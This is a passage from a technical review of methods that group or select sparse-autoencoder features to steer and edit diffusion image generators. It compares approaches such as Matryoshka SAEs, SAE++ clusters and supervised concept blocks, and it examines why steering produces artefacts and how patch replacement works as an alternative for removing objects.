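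Baker suggests that CASL may have scored poorly because the model and subject changed. Baker gives the original model as Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the main experiments of He and colleagues use DDPM++, DDPM and iDDPM, older generators that each specialise in one kind of picture, such as faces, churches or animals, and take no prompt. SDXL Turbo can draw any subject in one step, and it keeps receiving the prompt while the edit is applied. Baker also had to choose the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of training steps, because He and colleagues don't specify them. CASL's poor scores therefore show that it doesn't transfer easily to SDXL Turbo, but they don't refute the results on faces.

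### A single feature chosen by its pictures

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses one feature with its ordinary decoder direction. The program finds the feature from a short description such as "red dress", without labels and without first generating any picture of a red dress.

It prepares an index once for each SAE. For every feature, it collects the 64 pictures out of 10,000 in which the feature is strongest and cuts out the patch where it peaks. SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP that also places images and texts in one space, turns each patch into an embedding $e_{ij}$ of length one. The average of these embeddings, weighted by the feature's strengths $a_{ij}$ and scaled to length one, represents the feature:

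$$v_i\ \propto\ \sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,e_{ij}$$

The program then selects the feature whose $v_i$ is closest to the embedding of the description. For "red dress", the closest feature may be one for dresses, and adding it has no effect on a dress already in the image. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a contrastive search, which subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and looks for the feature closest to the difference. The program then adds the selected feature's decoder direction at every denoising step, inside an outline of the dress drawn by SAM 3.

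Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases with 100 target descriptions, covering colours, materials, patterns, appearance, and states such as an open umbrella. The generators were SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which are one-step diffusion transformers, and the slower model that SANA-Sprint is derived from. They scored each edit by how much it increased the SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the target description. As a reference, they also generated each scene from a prompt that included the target description, such as the red dress, and steered with the difference between the object's average activations in the two versions. This reference uses the whole activation and has the advantage of an image generated from the target description.

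The single feature achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the reference's gain with the best SAE for each generator, and 79%, 69% and 82% on average over 15 SAEs. The contrastive search beat the direct one in all 45 comparisons. Its average gain was about 40% larger on the two SANA models and 11% larger on Nitro. Rewriting the prompt also produced the requested change, but on SANA-Sprint it altered the rest of the picture more than twice as much.

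These results are good evidence that some edits don't need a group of features. It is less clear how far they extend, because Xu and colleagues never compared one feature with several. Most of their edits also change a property of an object that is already in the picture. When the edit makes a dress red, for example, the generator has already drawn the dress and SAM 3 has located it, so the feature only has to change the colour. To move a dress or paint one on an empty canvas, the edit has to supply everything that makes up a dress. Changes of state or shape were indeed harder than changes of colour or pattern.

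The percentages may also overstate the results of ordinary use. For each case, the program tried ten strengths and kept the one with the best score. SigLIP 2 scores determined both the feature and the strength, and also served as the final measure, so the procedure would not reveal whether SigLIP 2 overrates some visual quality. The reference's strength was selected in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve this problem.

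A further experiment suggests that a single feature is not always enough to suppress a style. Xu and colleagues used SAeUron's score to select one feature for each of ten styles, then lowered that feature. With the best settings that preserved other content, this suppressed the style in 53.8% of pictures on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro. Lowering a feature for a different style did so in only 3.5% and 1.2%, so the choice of feature mattered. With SAeUron itself, Cywiński and Deja reached 96.8%, also using one feature per style, but they had trained their SAE on pictures in those styles. In a general-purpose dictionary, a style may be spread over several features, so that lowering one of them is not enough.

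### Starting from a name or from a picture

Methods that start with a name have an advantage over NMF because anyone can check whether they worked. Tabulated results show that ESSI removes horses almost perfectly but fails on humans. Paint With Ember has no comparable figures, partly because there is no agreed target for a factor. A named group also applies to the whole generator. Once users have found the horse features, they can apply them to any picture, without the lighting or grass that a copied factor may bring.

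However, a named group carries less information about any particular horse. It has no map of where the horse is, so SAM 3 or the user has to specify where to apply the edit. It also doesn't specify the relative weights of its features. SAeUron and ESSI set these weights using averages over many images, so a horse built from them may not resemble the one in the picture. This does little harm when deleting horses, but it matters much more when a user wants to drag one horse to the left without changing its appearance.

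Searching by name also finds only concepts that someone thought to search for. NMF needs no list of concepts and can return a blend with no common name, such as a certain kind of haze over distant trees. Some named concepts are also poorly suited to such a search. "Architecture", for example, covers cottages and cathedrals, which may share few features, and it was one of the three objects on which ESSI fell far behind SAeUron. NMF can work without such shared features.

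The two approaches could be combined. For each factor in a picture, a program could multiply every feature's share of the mixture by its SAeUron score for "horse" and add up the results. The factor with the highest total would be the best candidate for the horse, and it would keep its own map and proportions. Unlike a label written by a language model, this choice would depend on how the features behave across many pictures. The method would fail if NMF had split the horse between two factors or merged it with the grass, but low or evenly divided totals would give some warning.

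## Learning broader concepts during training

NMF, k-means and the searches by name all combine the features of a trained SAE. But feature splitting arises during training, so researchers have also changed the training to make the SAE learn broader features.

### Dictionaries inside a dictionary

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nested several dictionaries inside one, like Russian dolls. The first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, the first 6,144 have to do the same, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

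$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in M}\Big\lVert x-b_{\text{pre}}-\sum_{i\le m} f_i\,d_i\Big\rVert^2,\qquad M=\{2048,\,6144,\,14336,\,30720,\,65536\}$$

An ordinary SAE has only the last of these errors. The encoder still computes every feature's strength once, and each smaller dictionary leaves out the features past its limit. Feature 100 therefore affects all five errors, while feature 50,000 affects only one.

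This pushes general concepts towards the front. Suppose that every animal patch is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for "animal" and one for the species, and that ten species are equally common. If the smallest dictionary had only one feature, an "animal" feature would account for half of each patch's squared size. A "cat" feature that includes the animal direction would account for all of a cat patch's squared size but only a quarter of any other patch's, or 32.5% on average across all patches.

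The nested loss also discourages absorption. If a combined cat feature later in the dictionary absorbed "animal", the smallest dictionary would have no feature for reconstructing cat patches, and its squared error on a cat patch would rise from 1 to 2.

Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using the first letters of words. A feature for words that begin with E should be active on "elephant" even if the SAE also has a feature for elephants. With an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter and the BatchTopK SAE needed three.

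Nesting reduced captured variance from 72% to 70% and made training take about 50% longer. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the full dictionary's error more weight, the language model performed better with the reconstructed activations, but absorption increased. In a model trained on chess games, where the concepts on the board are known, nesting had no clear advantage.

The loss treats each activation separately, so an early feature has to be useful in many patches. It doesn't have to cover a whole object, which matters for image editing. "Animal" qualifies because many species share it. A feature for an entire dog would qualify only if the patches of its muzzle, back and tail share a direction, which self-attention in earlier layers may or may not supply. The outline test of Tinaz and colleagues could check whether early features cover whole objects. If they do, they should match object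 outlines more often than late features.

Position features might also take early places, because a feature for the top border reduces the error in every picture. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly object that if an early direction lowers the error without meaning anything, every nested dictionary contains it. Nesting also doesn't ensure that a feature can be used for steering. Using a Matryoshka SAE, Kulkarni and colleagues found that a CLIP feature's interpretability only weakly predicts its steerability.

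### Clusters from a second autoencoder

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which narrow features belong under which broad one. SAE++, the method of Zhao and colleagues, does. It trains two SAEs together. The lower one rebuilds activations in the usual way, and the upper one rebuilds the lower one's decoder directions. This is possible because a decoder direction has as many numbers as an activation. If the directions for "truck" and "jeep" are similar, the upper SAE can rebuild much of both from a single "vehicle" direction. Leaving out the upper SAE's sparsity constraint, the joint loss is

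$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{lower}}(x)\big]+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert d_j-\hat d_j\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of lower features, $\hat d_j$ is the upper SAE's reconstruction of direction $d_j$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two SAEs. Each lower feature then joins the cluster of the upper feature that its direction activates most:

$$\pi(j)=\arg\max_{\ell}\,\big[g(d_j)\big]_\ell$$

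Here $g$ is the upper SAE's encoder. Zhao and colleagues call this design cascaded, to distinguish it from a stacked SAE, in which the upper SAE compresses the feature strengths of each activation. Their stacked version had to describe every combination of six active features with only two, and produced much less coherent groups.

Like Daujotas's k-means, SAE++ groups features whose directions are similar and puts each feature in one cluster. But SAE++ also changes the features, because the upper SAE's error moves the lower SAE's directions towards positions that are easier to group. Zhao and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing the images that activate each cluster's members, on a scale where 1 means that the members' average images have the same embedding direction. On ImageNet with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, SAE++ averaged 0.78, compared with 0.70 for ordinary hierarchical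 clustering. When the researchers stopped the upper SAE from influencing the lower one, the average fell to 0.63. The gain therefore seems to come from joint training, so adding an upper SAE to a finished one, such as Goodfire's, would probably not reproduce it.

The median score was a suspiciously high 0.9999, which means that in about half of the clusters the features respond to practically the same images. Features for trucks and jeeps ought to differ more than that. Joint training may have produced near-copies of one feature, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't penalise duplicates. The clusters also vary widely in size. Of the 162 with at least two features, the median cluster has four features and the largest has 763. The average is about 70, so a few large clusters hold most of the features.

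### Steering captions with ten clusters

Zhao and colleagues tested steering on captions rather than generated images. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that writes text about images. They trained both SAE++ and a Matryoshka SAE on activations from a late block of its vision network, using 20,000 photographs from the COCO dataset.

They picked ten SAE++ clusters at random. Because the Matryoshka SAE has no clusters, they matched each one with an equally large set of Matryoshka features, choosing those that ranked highest on the cluster's ten most activating training images. They then clamped the features, which means that they replaced each strength with a fixed value:

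$$f_j=\pm 3u \qquad \text{for every } j \text{ in the cluster}$$

Here $u$ is the average strength of the cluster's features on those ten images, calculated separately for each SAE. The positive value should insert the concept and the negative value suppress it. The SAE's reconstruction then replaced the original activation, and Qwen3-VL described the picture in one short sentence.

For insertion, each cluster had 100 new pictures. For suppression, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 cases in which the ordinary caption already expressed the concept. Four language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Nemotron-30B and Opus 4.8) judged whether each caption expressed it, without knowing which method had produced which caption. The average success rates were:

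| Method | Insertion | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| One random feature | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Matched Matryoshka set | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single feature of the cluster | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole SAE++ cluster | 71.0% | 40.1% |

The whole cluster scored highest with all four judges, with success rates of 67.8% to 73.3% for insertion and 35.7% to 43.6% for suppression. Based on Opus 4.8's verdicts, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant across the ten concepts. However, suppression failed more often than it worked, and a single random feature removed the concept from an eighth of the captions.

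The comparison with the Matryoshka SAE is not very informative, because the concepts came from SAE++ and the Matryoshka features had to match its clusters. A fairer test of grouping compares the whole cluster with its best single feature, and the cluster leads by 11 points for insertion and 6 for suppression. But clamping more features at the same value also moves the activation farther. Zhao and colleagues didn't include a random group of the same size, so part of the lead may come from this larger change in the activation.

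They also looked for side effects on 20 unrelated concepts. Whether a caption was judged to mention one of these concepts changed in only 0.4% of cases for insertion and 0.3% for suppression. Most of these concepts rarely appear in captions, so this check would miss many kinds of damage.

It's doubtful that the success with captions would carry over to pictures. SAE++ puts the truck and jeep features in one cluster because their directions are similar, not because they occur together. A caption can use the word "vehicle", but a picture has to show a particular kind, so clamping every feature in the cluster might make an image generator produce a mixture of truck and jeep. An NMF factor partly avoids this problem because its features were active together in a real picture.

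### Blocks for named concepts

CASL, which learns an edit for each concept, uses supervision after the SAE has been trained. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) built supervision into the SAE itself. They chose the concepts in advance, including hair and eye colours, poses, places, and objects such as a gun or a coffee cup. Each concept has a block of ten numbers, which takes its learned values when the prompt contains the concept and is zero otherwise. Because the listed concepts in a prompt determine which blocks are zero, training needs neither a sparsity penalty nor an encoder.

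The program learns the block values $y_k$ together with a decoder that rebuilds prompt embeddings, the vectors through which the prompt guides Stable Diffusion 3.5. If $S$ is the set of concepts in a prompt and $W_k$ is the part of the decoder that reads block $k$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat x=\sum_{k\in S} W_k\,\sigma(y_k)=\sum_{k\in S} g_k$$

A block has the same values in every prompt that contains its concept, so it always contributes the same vector $g_k$. Ten numbers per concept can therefore represent no more than one number could. In this design, larger blocks could at most change how training proceeds, though El Harzli and colleagues suggest using them to separate concepts more finely. For that, the blocks would need values that vary between prompts, which requires an encoder that they describe but didn't train.

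Training used about 1,500 prompt embeddings of roughly 1.3 million numbers each and took 12 minutes on one graphics processor. To edit a picture, the program changes the blocks, decodes them and passes the new embedding to the generator:

- Removing a gun sets its block to zero, which subtracts $g_{\text{gun}}$.
- Inserting a coffee cup fills its block with the learned values, which adds $g_{\text{coffee}}$.
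- Swapping brown hair for blond does both, which adds $g_{\text{blond}}-g_{\text{brown}}$.

El Harzli and colleagues left certain combinations out of the training prompts, such as blond hair with blue eyes in particular scenes, and then produced them by swapping blocks. They checked more than 50 pictures by eye and found the right hair colour in every one. They concede that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes change the rest of the image. They show the other edits only as examples. They also don't compare swapping blocks with the obvious alternative of naming the concept in the prompt, such as by typing "blond", which would work for every concept on the list because all of them come from prompts.

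Kulkarni and colleagues combine learned features with prescribed ones. They kept the 30,000 features of their CLIP SAE with the best combined scores for interpretability and steerability, then trained new features for concepts missing from the rest of the dictionary, using CLIP's own classifications of the images as labels. When they steered an image generator based on Stable Diffusion 2.1, average steerability rose by only 2.1%. It rose more for the captioning model LLaVA, from 0.198 to 0.261 in one test. The retained features scored 0.263 in that test and the new ones 0.231, so the higher average came mainly from discarding weak features, while the new ones added coverage of missing concepts.

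### Compared with factorising each image

| | Same unit in every image | Labels | Training | Control over place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF on one image | no, only the features stay the same | none | none beyond the SAE | a strength in every patch |
| Matryoshka SAE | yes | none | a new SAE, about 50% longer | a strength in every patch, if trained on patches |
| SAE++ | yes | none | two new SAEs together | a strength in every patch, if trained on patches |
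| Supervised blocks | yes | a concept list and matching prompts | 12 minutes for 1,500 prompts | none in a prompt embedding |

A unit that stays the same across images is useful for repeated edits, such as removing every car from a hundred pictures. But retraining the SAE can change the unit. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

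Learned units need no labels, though someone has to work out what each one means. Supervised blocks come with names, but to add a concept that isn't on the list, such as a bicycle, a user has to write new prompts and train again.

Blocks in a prompt embedding also can't specify where the coffee cup goes. Matryoshka features could if trained on SDXL Turbo's patches, but a broad "dog" feature leaves out the details that distinguish one dog from another. To move the dog without changing it, the program must also move the narrower features, which an NMF factor groups together. NMF could also be run on a Matryoshka SAE. A "dog" feature that is active from muzzle to tail would link parts that otherwise share no patch, making them more likely to end up in one factor.

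Of these methods, NMF takes the least compute to add to an existing editor because it needs no new SAE. For its main experiments, SAE++ trained on about 500 million activations, counting repeats. At 256 patches per picture, SDXL Turbo would have to generate nearly two million pictures to supply that many without repeats.

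## When steering damages the image

Several of the tests above suggested that a feature can detect an object without being able to control it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested detection and control separately in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They report that SAE features locate objects reliably, but that steering with the same features often leaves blotches, blank areas or ghostly outlines.

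Language models show a similar gap. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sort features by whether they mainly reflect the model's input or affect its output, and propose a way to find features that steer well. Cassano and colleagues instead chose features with SAeUron's score, which measures only when a feature is active. Some of the gap they found may therefore come from choosing the wrong features.

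### Four systems that remove objects

The study compares four systems on the 20 objects of UnlearnCanvas. The first is SAeUron. The second is *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tunes an SAE with labels taken from the prompts so that each object has one main feature of its own. The third is Guided SAEs, which Härle and colleagues developed for language models and which also tie features to labelled concepts during training. The fourth uses the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo.

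The first three edit a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at up.1.1, a block in the second half of the network. Cassano and colleagues used up.0.1 in SDXL Turbo, the block that mainly affects colour and texture.

All four systems change a patch only if a feature is stronger there than its average over a validation set. SAeUron and SAEmnesia then apply SAeUron's negative multiplier. The other two shift every patch that passes the threshold by a fixed multiple of a decoder direction.

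These are large changes. In the earlier SAeUron example, a multiplier of −5 took a feature from 4 to −10. At −15, the middle of the range that SAeUron and SAEmnesia search, the same feature would fall to −30. The SAE's decoder never received a negative strength during training.

### Activations outside the normal range

To see what this does to the generator, Cassano and colleagues generated one picture per object with and without steering, and recorded the activations of the patches where the SAE had detected the object. They compared the individual numbers in each activation and its length.

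| System | Numbers outside the original distribution | Lengths outside the original distribution | Pictures with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| Guided SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without steering, 2% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% of those from SDXL Turbo had artefacts. Most original activations had a length of about 100, while some steered ones reached 1,000.

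The guided SAE's seemingly contradictory figures are compatible, because an activation can have an unusual length even if most of its numbers are ordinary. If an activation has 1,280 numbers and a length of 100, a typical number in it has a size of 2.8. Adding a perpendicular change of the same length raises the total length to 141 and the typical size to 4.0. Normal activations contain many numbers of that size, but there may be no normal activation with a length of 141.

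The activation figures are for the median multiplier, which seems to be the middle of the range tried, not the median of the values each system ended up using. If so, SAEmnesia's figures are for a multiplier of −15, but its average in practice is −6.6, so they would overstate how far it normally pushes activations. SAeUron's figures would be too low, since its average is −21.25.

Leaving out the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the SAE misses, is unlikely to be the main cause. This normally makes an activation shorter, so it wouldn't explain lengths of 1,000. Cywiński and Deja add the error back, but the formula that Cassano and colleagues give for SAeUron and SAEmnesia omits it.

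Some evidence suggests that unusual activations cause the artefacts. SDXL Turbo has the highest share of unusual numbers and the most artefacts, and the guided SAE has the lowest share and the fewest. Unusual lengths don't follow this pattern, since almost all of the guided SAE's lengths are outside the original distribution. Four systems that differ in many ways are also too few to establish a cause.

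A better test would vary the multiplier within one system and measure activations and artefacts together. Cassano and colleagues show examples of this for horses, where large negative multipliers produced severe artefacts and weaker ones left part of the horse in the picture. For the example pictures in the SAEmnesia paper, they used a multiplier of just −1 and steered only in the final 25 denoising steps, explicitly to reduce artefacts.

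### What people saw

The artefact rates come from Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. It was told to call a picture bad if it contained a large blob that didn't fit the style, was mostly one colour, or showed a faint silhouette on a flat background. Noisy or abstract pictures were acceptable if their style was consistent. The instructions don't mention distorted objects or garbled detail.

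Cassano and colleagues checked the model's assessments against those of 18 people on a sample of 150 pictures, including some made with patch replacement, their alternative to steering.

| Judge | No steering | SAEmnesia steering | Patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 0.0% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 10.0% | 39.5% | 14.0% |

People found artefacts in more than twice as many steered pictures as the model did, but in fewer of the other pictures. They agreed with one another fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The model's rates are therefore more useful for ranking methods than for estimating how many pictures are damaged, and SAEmnesia's true rate may be much higher than 49.8%.

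### Copying patches instead of steering

Patch replacement uses SAE features only to find the object. The program marks the patches where the object's features are active, adds a border one patch wide, and overwrites each marked patch with the activation of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same picture:

$$x'_p=\begin{cases}x_{q} & \text{if } p \text{ is marked, with } q \text{ drawn at random from the unmarked patches}\\ x_p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

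To remove a horse from a field, the program fills the horse's patches with activations from the grass and sky. The generator has just computed these activations, so none is too long or contains impossible values. A sky activation in the middle of a field is still out of place, but Cassano and colleagues found that the replacement patches had nearly the same distribution as all patches. The program also has no multiplier to tune, whereas the four steering methods try between six and nine multipliers for each object.

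The table shows removal and style retention, the benchmark's UA and CRA.

| System | Artefacts after replacement | Removal, steering | Removal, replacement | Style retention, steering | Style retention, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 74.1% | 86.6% |
| SAEmnesia | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 98.0% |
| Guided SAE | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
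| SDXL Turbo SAE | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% | not measured | not measured |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacement roughly halves the guided SAE's artefact rate and cuts the rates of SAeUron and SAEmnesia by more than two thirds. It removes slightly fewer objects than steering with SAeUron or SAEmnesia, but many more than steering with the guided SAE.

In a second study, 26 people compared pictures made with SAEmnesia and with replacement. They preferred replacement in 885 of the 927 judgements that weren't ties (95.5%), or about three quarters of all judgements. In 231 of the 256 ties, almost a fifth of all judgements, they rated both pictures bad. The study used only 47 pairs of pictures, and the published confidence interval of 93.9% to 96.6% seems to treat every judgement as independent, so it is probably too narrow. However, the preference is far too strong for this to change the conclusion.

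Replacement helped much less with some objects than with others. With SAeUron's features, the artefact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. If the features miss part of a dog, the program may leave that part in place or copy it elsewhere. If they mark the whole picture, the program has nothing left to copy and inserts random noise instead.

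The border also matters. Replacement with SAeUron's features removed 85.4% of objects with the border but only 49.1% without it, which Cassano and colleagues attribute to information about an object spreading into neighbouring patches. This spread probably also explains why copying the nearest unmarked patch worked worse than copying a random one, since the nearest patch is the most likely to contain traces of the object. In one comparison using SAEmnesia's features, copying the nearest patch removed 59.5% of objects and copying a random one removed 77.8%. A border two patches wide removed slightly more objects with SAEmnesia's features, but it reduced the share of other objects that the classifier still recognised from 91.9% to 85.2%.

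These results make the claim of reliable detection seem somewhat overstated. Example pictures show the marked area tightening around the object as denoising proceeds, but Cassano and colleagues don't compare that area with an outline from a segmentation program. The SAEmnesia paper provides better evidence. In it, they tried to identify the object from the SAE's features. For most of the denoising process, an object's top feature alone identified it almost as accurately as all the features together. This shows that the feature indicates which object is present, but not that it covers all of the object's patches.

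It's also unclear how much the benefit depends on copying real activations. When the program filled the marked patches with random noise, without a border, the three benchmark scores averaged 89.9%, compared with 91.0% for copied patches. The benchmark doesn't measure artefacts, and Cassano and colleagues don't give an artefact rate for noise. If noise also produced clean pictures, keeping activations in their normal range would matter less than they suggest.

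Most of the pictures in UnlearnCanvas imitate paintings, so a badly filled patch may be less noticeable than it would be in a photograph. A test on removing nudity from photorealistic pictures supports this. With SAEmnesia, replacement still produced artefacts in 39.7% of the pictures, though this was far fewer than the 98% with steering.

### The weak result on SDXL Turbo

Steering evidently damaged many of SDXL Turbo's pictures while removing only 13.9% of the objects, and some of that 13.9% may be classifier error. In Baker's sample of 100 unedited SDXL Turbo pictures, the benchmark's original object classifier was wrong on about 9% of the objects, so a program that changed nothing might seem to remove about that many.

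Replacement's removal rate was no better, at 14.4%, so its 8% artefact rate isn't strong evidence that it edits cleanly. The images may have stayed clean because replacement barely affected the objects. The low removal rate also suggests that the choice between steering and copying wasn't the main problem. Either the features didn't mark the right patches, or the generator can draw the object without the information in up.0.1. Both are plausible for such a late block, since earlier blocks have largely settled the composition and the prompt still names the object.

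Baker removed most objects at down.2.1, where SAeUron scored 0.960 on the average of removal and retention. In the study by Cassano and colleagues, the same average for SDXL Turbo is 0.497, about what an editor that does nothing would score. The difference in block can explain only part of this gap, because when Baker repeated the test at up.0.1, four selection methods still scored between 0.730 and 0.798 with searched strengths.

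Several other differences could account for the rest:

- Baker's version of SAeUron can use up to 30 features per object, while the formula that Cassano and colleagues give for SDXL Turbo uses a single decoder direction.
- Baker scales each feature's change by how strong the feature is in the patch, while Cassano and colleagues shift every marked patch by the same amount.
- Baker's retrained object classifier was right 99% of the time. Cassano and colleagues don't mention retraining theirs.

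The edit itself may also contain an error. Cassano and colleagues' formula subtracts a negative multiple of the object's direction, which would strengthen the object. This is probably a misprint, since the guided SAE uses the same formula and removed 78.1% of objects.

Training an SAE with labels didn't solve the problem on SDXL Turbo either. In a preliminary test in the SAEmnesia paper, Cassano and colleagues raised removal to 63.6%, but the classifier then recognised only 45.2% of the other objects. They call the comparison noisy and say a fair one would need retrained classifiers.

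Baker's results suggest that up.0.1 is a bad place to remove objects. One of Baker's measures, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the edited pictures as a set with the unedited ones, and a higher value means a larger change. For SAeUron, the FID was 15.1 at down.2.1 and 59.6 at up.0.1. However, 95% of the pictures in each set showed objects that the edit wasn't meant to remove, so a low FID doesn't rule out artefacts where an object was removed. Nobody has published an artefact rate for down.2.1.

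### What this means for factors

No published test of this kind seems to cover NMF factors, and the edits in Paint With Ember work quite differently from those tested. Erasing a factor sets its strengths to zero and never makes them negative, so the feature that SAeUron would push from 4 to −30 would drop by 4 instead of 34. The damage that Cassano and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how often erasing a factor would spoil a picture.

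Painting adds positive amounts, but that doesn't make it safe. If $d$ has length one, the length of a steered activation follows from

$$\lVert x+\alpha d\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+2\alpha\,x\cdot d+\alpha^2$$

When an activation $x$ already points partly along $d$, adding more of $d$ lengthens it more than subtracting the same amount. For example, if $x$ has length 100 and $x\cdot d=10$, adding 40 units of $d$ makes its length 111, while subtracting 40 units makes it 104. A program could therefore cap each feature at the highest strength it normally reaches, and warn the user when overlapping factors make an activation unusually long.

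Factors can also make activations too short. If the app rebuilds each patch from its factors alone, it loses the part of the activation that the factors don't capture. The SAE of Surkov and colleagues missed 26% of the variance with $k=10$. If the missing part is perpendicular to the rest, an error of that size typically makes activations about 14% shorter, measured from their mean, and NMF's own error would shorten them further. Counting the numbers outside the normal range would miss this, because every number in a shortened activation can fall within that range.

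Dragging a factor resembles patch replacement, since both put content from one part of a picture into another. But Paint With Ember passes the moved strengths through the decoder, whereas replacement copies the activations themselves. An editor could combine the two by using the factor's map to find the dog, copying its original activations to the new position, and filling the gap with activations from the lawn. The moved dog would keep details that the SAE missed, but the user could no longer adjust its fur by changing feature weights, and any flower that shared a patch with the dog would move too.

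The border effect may also apply to erasing. An editor that clears only the patches on a factor's map could leave enough of the dog in neighbouring patches for later layers to redraw it. Clearing one more patch on each side might prevent this, but erasing a dog that covers 5 × 5 patches of a 16 × 16 grid would then leave a 7 × 7 hole, almost twice the dog's area.
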